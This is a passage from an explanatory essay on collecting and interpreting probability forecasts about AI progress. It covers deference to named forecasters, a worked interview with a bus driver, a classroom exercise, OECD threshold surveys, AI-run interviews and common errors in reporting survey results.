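Anyone could answer the survey, so it is weak evidence about the forums as a whole and weaker evidence about the general public. People with a view of their own may have been more likely to reply, and some may have claimed one because these communities admire independent thinking. One user could not remember whether they had answered "myself", but wrote that this would have been an exaggeration because they mostly had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. They suspected that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them more than they would have liked.

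The survey had no question about how much weight people gave to each name, and it didn't define how much thinking makes a view one's own. So it probably understates deference, by an unknown amount. Cotra has since judged some of her forecasts of AI progress far too conservative, and anyone who had copied them would have made the same mistake.

### Saying whom one defers to

The 2022 post proposed that people say where a date comes from. A person who would otherwise answer "2040" might say that she takes Cotra's date because Cotra seems to have thought about it most, or that she has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. Someone who hears three people name Cotra can then count them as one source.

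TsviBT (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, makes the same proposal with a personal example. When people asked in 2016 why TsviBT worked on decision theory, TsviBT gave a technical argument, but now wishes the answer had been "mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", along with an interest in the subject and a knowledge of mathematics. Listeners could then have questioned Yudkowsky's reasons instead of assuming that everybody agreed. Wei Dai objected in the comments that people who were going to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied these questions and formed their own judgement. It is harder to expect this of people who work in other fields, such as pharmacists.

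The remedy works only if people know they are deferring. Another commenter on the 2022 post warned that people who hear a forecast with technical reasons may believe the reasons convinced them, when in fact they trusted the speaker. They may also have heard only one side's arguments.

### Does everyone need their own timeline?

Forum users were still arguing in 2026 about when to defer to other people's forecasts. One said they had half-seriously considered writing a forecaster's name on each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around that person's forecast. They later decided this was a mistake, because people who defer blindly can't revise their views when something happens, and because surveys and prediction markets need participants who think independently. But they also thought it absurd to expect people to ignore all existing forecasts and work out a date from scratch,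 and recommended learning enough about the arguments to choose sources well.

Others disagreed about whether superforecasters are a good source. One critic gave their views on AI almost no weight because they had repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. A defender replied that AI's effects also depend on regulation and on how quickly businesses adopt it, and that nobody has a proven record on all of these. The defender thought that people who can't find a clear expert are too quick to trust themselves, and suggested arguing from one's own view but acting partly on other people's, much as the pharmacist does with her two numbers.

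A non-expert can also spread her forecast across the range of expert opinion instead of choosing one expert to follow. If the pharmacist finds two specialists equally credible, and one says 60% while the other says 10%, she can say 35%. One advocate of this approach gave 2038 as a median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

*Enough about AI timelines* questions whether most people need to follow the subject so closely, and argues that a plan is probably bad if it changes with every new model. The pharmacist can use her decision threshold to check whether she needs to follow it. If a course is worth taking at any probability above 5%, she should take it at both her 10% and her 25%, and she doesn't have to decide how far to trust the specialists. If her threshold is 15%, she should take the course at 25% but not at 10%, and it is worth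 her time to find out why the specialists' probability is so much higher than her own.

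## How is this kind of questioning used in practice?

An interviewer can fit most of the questions described so far into a conversation of about twenty minutes. In the invented example below, Tom drives a city bus. The interviewer wants to know how likely he thinks it is that, by the end of 2032, his city will have a public bus route that runs at least five days a week with no employee on board.

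### One conversation, from first number to written record

Tom says 50%. When the interviewer asks whether that is an estimate, he says he has no idea, because it will either happen or it won't. She asks which numbers would seem clearly wrong to him. He rules out anything below 10% or above 40%, then settles on 20%. If she had stopped at his first answer, she would have recorded a forecast he didn't hold. But he has only just arrived at 20%, and tomorrow he might say 15% or 30%.

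She then asks why he didn't say 5% or 60%. Tom says that driverless cars already carry passengers in some cities, so steering is no longer the obstacle. But he spends much of his shift securing wheelchairs and calming drunk passengers, and he can't see who would do that on a bus without a driver. His reasons fit a low number and seem to come from his own work, though he may have picked them up from his union. The number could still be wrong, since a bus company could send staff only when a passenger calls for help.

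Asked whether he has heard anyone else make a prediction, Tom remembers the head of a self-driving company saying on the radio that most buses would be driverless in five years. He didn't believe it, but he would have said 10% if he hadn't heard it. His independent impression is therefore 10% and his all-things-considered view is 20%, as far as he can judge the programme's effect on him.

The interviewer also asks Tom whether the buses at his depot will park themselves at night by the same date, which he is unlikely to have heard discussed. Tom says 60%, because there are no passengers in the depot. This follows from the reasons he gave earlier, so he probably isn't just repeating the radio programme. If he had said 10% again, she would have asked what was stopping the buses in the depot.

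To get an evidence threshold, she asks what would move him to 50%. He says it would take another city in the country running such a route for a full year by the end of 2029. He gives that a 30% chance and says he would stay at 20% if it didn't happen. These answers are inconsistent, because 30% × 50% + 70% × 20% is 29%, not his current 20%. She shows him the calculation and asks which number he trusts least. He lowers the other city's chance to 10% and says he would drop to 17% if no city managed it, which brings the average back to about 20%.

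Tom can see how his numbers depend on each other, but only after she did the arithmetic. Another person might have kept the 30% and raised the main forecast to 29%. The written record should therefore include his first answers as well as the corrected ones:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Respondent and date | Bus driver, no work in AI; 5 December 2026 |
| Event | Public route in his city, at least five days a week, no employee on board, by the end of 2032 |
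| How to check | The bus company's timetable and staffing rules |
| Forecast | 20%, range 10–40% (first answer: 50%, "no idea") |
| Without the radio programme | 10% |
| Related forecast | 60% that depot buses park themselves by the same date |
| Evidence threshold | Another city runs such a route for a year by the end of 2029: 50% if it does, 17% if not |
| Chance of that event | 10% (first answer: 30%) |
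| Review | 15 January 2030 |

At the review, she asks for a new forecast before she reads him the old one. By then they will know whether another city has run such a route, and she can compare his new number with the one he promised for that outcome, either 50% or 17%. The main forecast resolves three years later, and one result will give her almost no evidence about his calibration.

### Forecasting in a classroom

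*Propel AI hands-on session* (Potts, 2025) describes a group version planned for a class at Stanford University on 11 April 2025. Small groups were to list what their members knew about, including hobbies and places they had lived, and recall predictions they had got right or badly wrong. As a warm-up, they would taste two chocolates with the same cocoa content and match each to the maker's description of its flavour. They would then score claims about AI from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". The claims included that an AI-written novel would reach the New York Times bestseller list by 2028 and that AI pets would make up 0.7% of American household pets in 2040.

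Groups could rewrite a claim before they scored it, which is good practice in writing questions. For the claim about a novel, they would have to decide whether a book still counts if a human edited it heavily. But if one group scores its version at 30 and another scores its own at 70, the difference may come from the wording rather than from disagreement. One claim also needs correcting before anyone scores it, because it compares the number of software engineers in 2028 with 26.9 million in 2023, while the evidence printed below it gives that figure for 2022.

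That evidence may also influence the scores. Under the claim that there will be fewer software engineers, Potts reminds students that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, and adds that the number of radiologists has grown since. Students have good reason to consider this, but a teacher who chose different examples might have got different scores.

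The students could check only their answer about the chocolates right away, and a group that guessed had an even chance of being right. The AI claims have deadlines between 2028 and 2040. Potts set aside the last 15 minutes to collect the scores for future assessment, but the plan includes no date for that assessment and no way to measure improvement. People who test themselves with Carlini's questionnaire or the AI Digest survey also wait a year or more for most results. To find out whether lessons help, a teacher could give a class twenty questions that resolve within a month, teach a random half of the students about base rates and calibration, and then give everyone twenty more.

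### Who uses published forecasts?

In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its chair, Yoshua Bengio, says the report drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving cited the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament when it invited proposals for harder tests of AI agents, and it later granted $25 million for such tests. Participants in the tournament had disagreed about the dangers of AI but broadly agreed on how fast benchmark scores would rise, so the existing benchmarks could not settle their dispute. The funder's page gives the forecasts as part of its reasoning, though it might have paid for new tests anyway.

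The institute's chief executive claims much more in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, saying that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards and has advised senior US national security officials. The institute shares details with its funders but says confidentiality prevents it from publishing most of them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the advice changed any decisions or made them better. One critic replied that superforecasters badly underestimate the risk of extinction from AI, so advice based on their forecasts may have made company policies worse.

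The chief executive was answering *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. The forecaster estimates that effective altruism donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and finds no case where it led to demonstrably better decisions. Most of this work relied on skilled forecasters and experts. There seems to be no documented case of a government or company changing a decision because of probabilities from the general public.

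*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former adviser at the British Treasury, suggests why policy officials make little use of forecasts. When the adviser asked dozens of them about large forecasting reports, most laughed and said they had no time to read them. Senior officials often send back advice containing raw percentages because they consider it too technical for a minister. The adviser thinks numbers are most useful when two people in the same meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart, a disagreement that words like "likely" had hidden. The adviser now runs an organisation that sells forecasting workshops, and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the method is easy to try.

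### The 2024 consultation on thresholds

Governments also ask people about AI without asking for probabilities. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of experts and an open public consultation, both carried out in 2024 with the OECD. A threshold here is a point, set in advance, above which an AI system needs extra precautions. One kind, the risk threshold, depends on how likely and how severe a harm is, so it works like a decision threshold for a company or government.

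The researchers invited 379 experts and extended the deadline three times. In the end, 166 took part and 116 finished. The experts rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and disagreed most strongly with the idea that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). About 160 people rated the statements in the first question, but only about 113 rated those in the last, so the later results come from the experts who stayed with the survey longest.

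Anyone could sign in to an OECD website and answer six open questions, and 45 people did. They were clearly not typical members of the public. At least three had also taken the expert survey. The first question was which publications on AI risk thresholds they had found useful, and they recommended 79 resources, nearly half of them academic papers.

Neither group had to say what probability of harm would be too high, so the answers can help a government decide who should set a threshold, but not where to set it. Among the experts, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, and one consultation participant objected that nobody can agree on how to determine the probability. Schuett and colleagues warn that they never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and so may have suggested that they were. They say their findings can serve as evidence in policy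 discussions, but this doesn't show that the findings have influenced policy.

A pollster could, for example, ask a random sample of people what yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people should require a company to withdraw an AI system. Answers would depend heavily on the question's format, as they did for extinction, so the pollster would need to test several formats. It would also help to ask about policies directly, as Karger and colleagues did in their economic survey.

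### Interviews run by AI systems

A poll can reach thousands of people, but the pollster usually can't ask each of them what they meant. AI systems can now do that. Anthropic (2025) tested one in 10- to 15-minute interviews with 1,250 professionals. Researchers set the study's aims and edit the questions Claude drafts. Claude then interviews each person, choosing follow-up questions based on their answers, and helps look for common themes.

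Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 70 languages during one week of December 2025, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Each interview took 10 to 15 minutes, so one person working eight hours a day would have needed about 1,700 to 2,500 days to do them all. Claude asked what people would want from AI if they had a magic wand, whether AI had already brought them closer to it, and how AI could develop in ways that went against it, but it didn't ask for probabilities.

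Follow-up questions changed what people seemed to want. Many first talked about productivity, but when Claude asked what this would make possible for them, they talked about life outside work. Someone who wanted help with email turned out to want more time with family, which a form with a single question would have missed. In a survey of forecasts, follow-up questions could reveal that one person said 50% because they had no idea, while another got the number from a podcast.

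The same follow-up might also have put an answer into people's heads. If an interviewer asks what deeper hope lies behind faster email, "time with my children" is an appealing answer even for someone who hadn't thought of it before. The follow-up affects the published results too, because Claude assigned each person a single main wish. Researchers could measure this effect by having the AI system ask a random half of respondents a neutral follow-up, such as "Can you say more?" Anthropic also acknowledges that asking about hopes before concerns may have led people to dwell on the positive. It left out people who didn't answer the question about concerns, but those who did may have put less effort into it because it came later.

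*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human interviewers by randomly assigning 41 university students to a text chat with one or the other. The chats were about times when the students had needed help with their studies. Neither the AI nor the two humans were expert interviewers, and the AI was a small model that is now far behind the best.

| Per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
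|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| How specific the answers were (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI interviewer collected more text mainly because it took about 3 seconds to write a question, while the human interviewers took 39. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points in specificity. Five students, all with the AI interviewer, skipped questions a total of 22 times. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or grown tired of its questions. The system also malfunctioned on the first day and repeated itself, so the researchers discarded the four affected interviews.

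Other studies also point to both benefits and risks of AI interviewing. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that AI interviews brought out arguments that a thorough standard questionnaire had missed, and that respondents rated them about as highly as an ordinary survey. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites research in which AI phone interviewers got fewer blank answers than web forms but had a higher risk of asking leading questions. The review *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) concluded that the quality of AI-written follow-up questions was still unclear. When collecting forecasts, researchers should at least instruct the AI not to mention any probability before the respondent does, and publish the transcripts.

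### How results are misreported

Anthropic says in its report that it interviewed only people who already used Claude, yet it also writes that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively." The technology site The Next Web made a broader claim in its headline, *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. A sample of 80,508 people would make the 67% figure accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points if it were random, but interviewing more Claude users doesn't make up for leaving out everyone else, including people who tried AI and gave it up. In Anthropic's YouGov survey, which included Americans who don't use AI, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

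Another problem with the 67% is that Anthropic seems to have counted interviews in the middle of the scale as negative. It had each interview rated from 1 to 7 and counted 5 or above as positive. A chart in the same report gives the average rate of "negative" sentiment as 33%. The two percentages add up to 100%, so the 33% appears to include interviews rated 4.

Reporters can also mistake the share of people who expect something for the probability that it will happen. In Anthropic's August 2026 poll, 39% of Americans expected a Nobel-level discovery, which a reporter could wrongly describe as "Americans see a 39% chance" of one. Gizmodo made a similar mistake when it reported LEAP's 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

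Averages mislead when a few answers are extreme. If nine people put the risk of a disaster at 1% and one person puts it at 90%, the mean is 9.9%, which is far from what any of them believes. The median is 1%, which doesn't reflect the one person who is very worried. The AI researchers whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5% had a mean estimate of 16.2%, so a campaigner could quote the mean and a sceptic the median, both accurately, from the same survey. Readers need both the mean and the median, and preferably the full spread of answers.

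### What each use costs

The times for the two conversations below are rough estimates, and the other figures come from the projects described above.

| Use | Respondents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-question conversation | 1 or 2 | About 5 minutes |
| Interview like Tom's | 1 | About 20 minutes, plus a review call |
| Stanford exercise | One class | One session, then years until the claims resolve |
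| AI Digest's yearly survey | 421 in 2025 | About 40 to 80 hours to set up the 2026 round, then a year's wait |
| Thresholds survey and consultation | 166 experts and 45 others | About a month for the experts and two months for the public |
| Claude's interviews | 80,508 | 10–15 minutes each, within one week |
| LEAP | About 1,800 | Repeated surveys from 2025 to 2028 |

The organiser of the AI Digest survey gave its set-up time in a reply to the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The organiser had logged 18 hours and guessed that helpers spent another 20 to 60. Even for that amount of work, the organiser found the survey's impact unclear and called the decision to repeat it borderline.

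When the people who have to decide are already in the room, it is enough to ask them "How likely is it?" and "What would change your mind?" A poll of a larger population needs about 400 randomly chosen people to measure a share to within 5 percentage points, or about 1,100 to measure it to within 3, and more if many of those chosen refuse. Tom's employer could ask 400 randomly chosen drivers how likely they think driverless routes are, and have an AI system interview 40 of them about their reasons. To find out whether the drivers change their minds, it would have to ask the same people again a year later. It would need a panel like LEAP, with many questions over several years, only if it wanted to know whose forecasts to trust.
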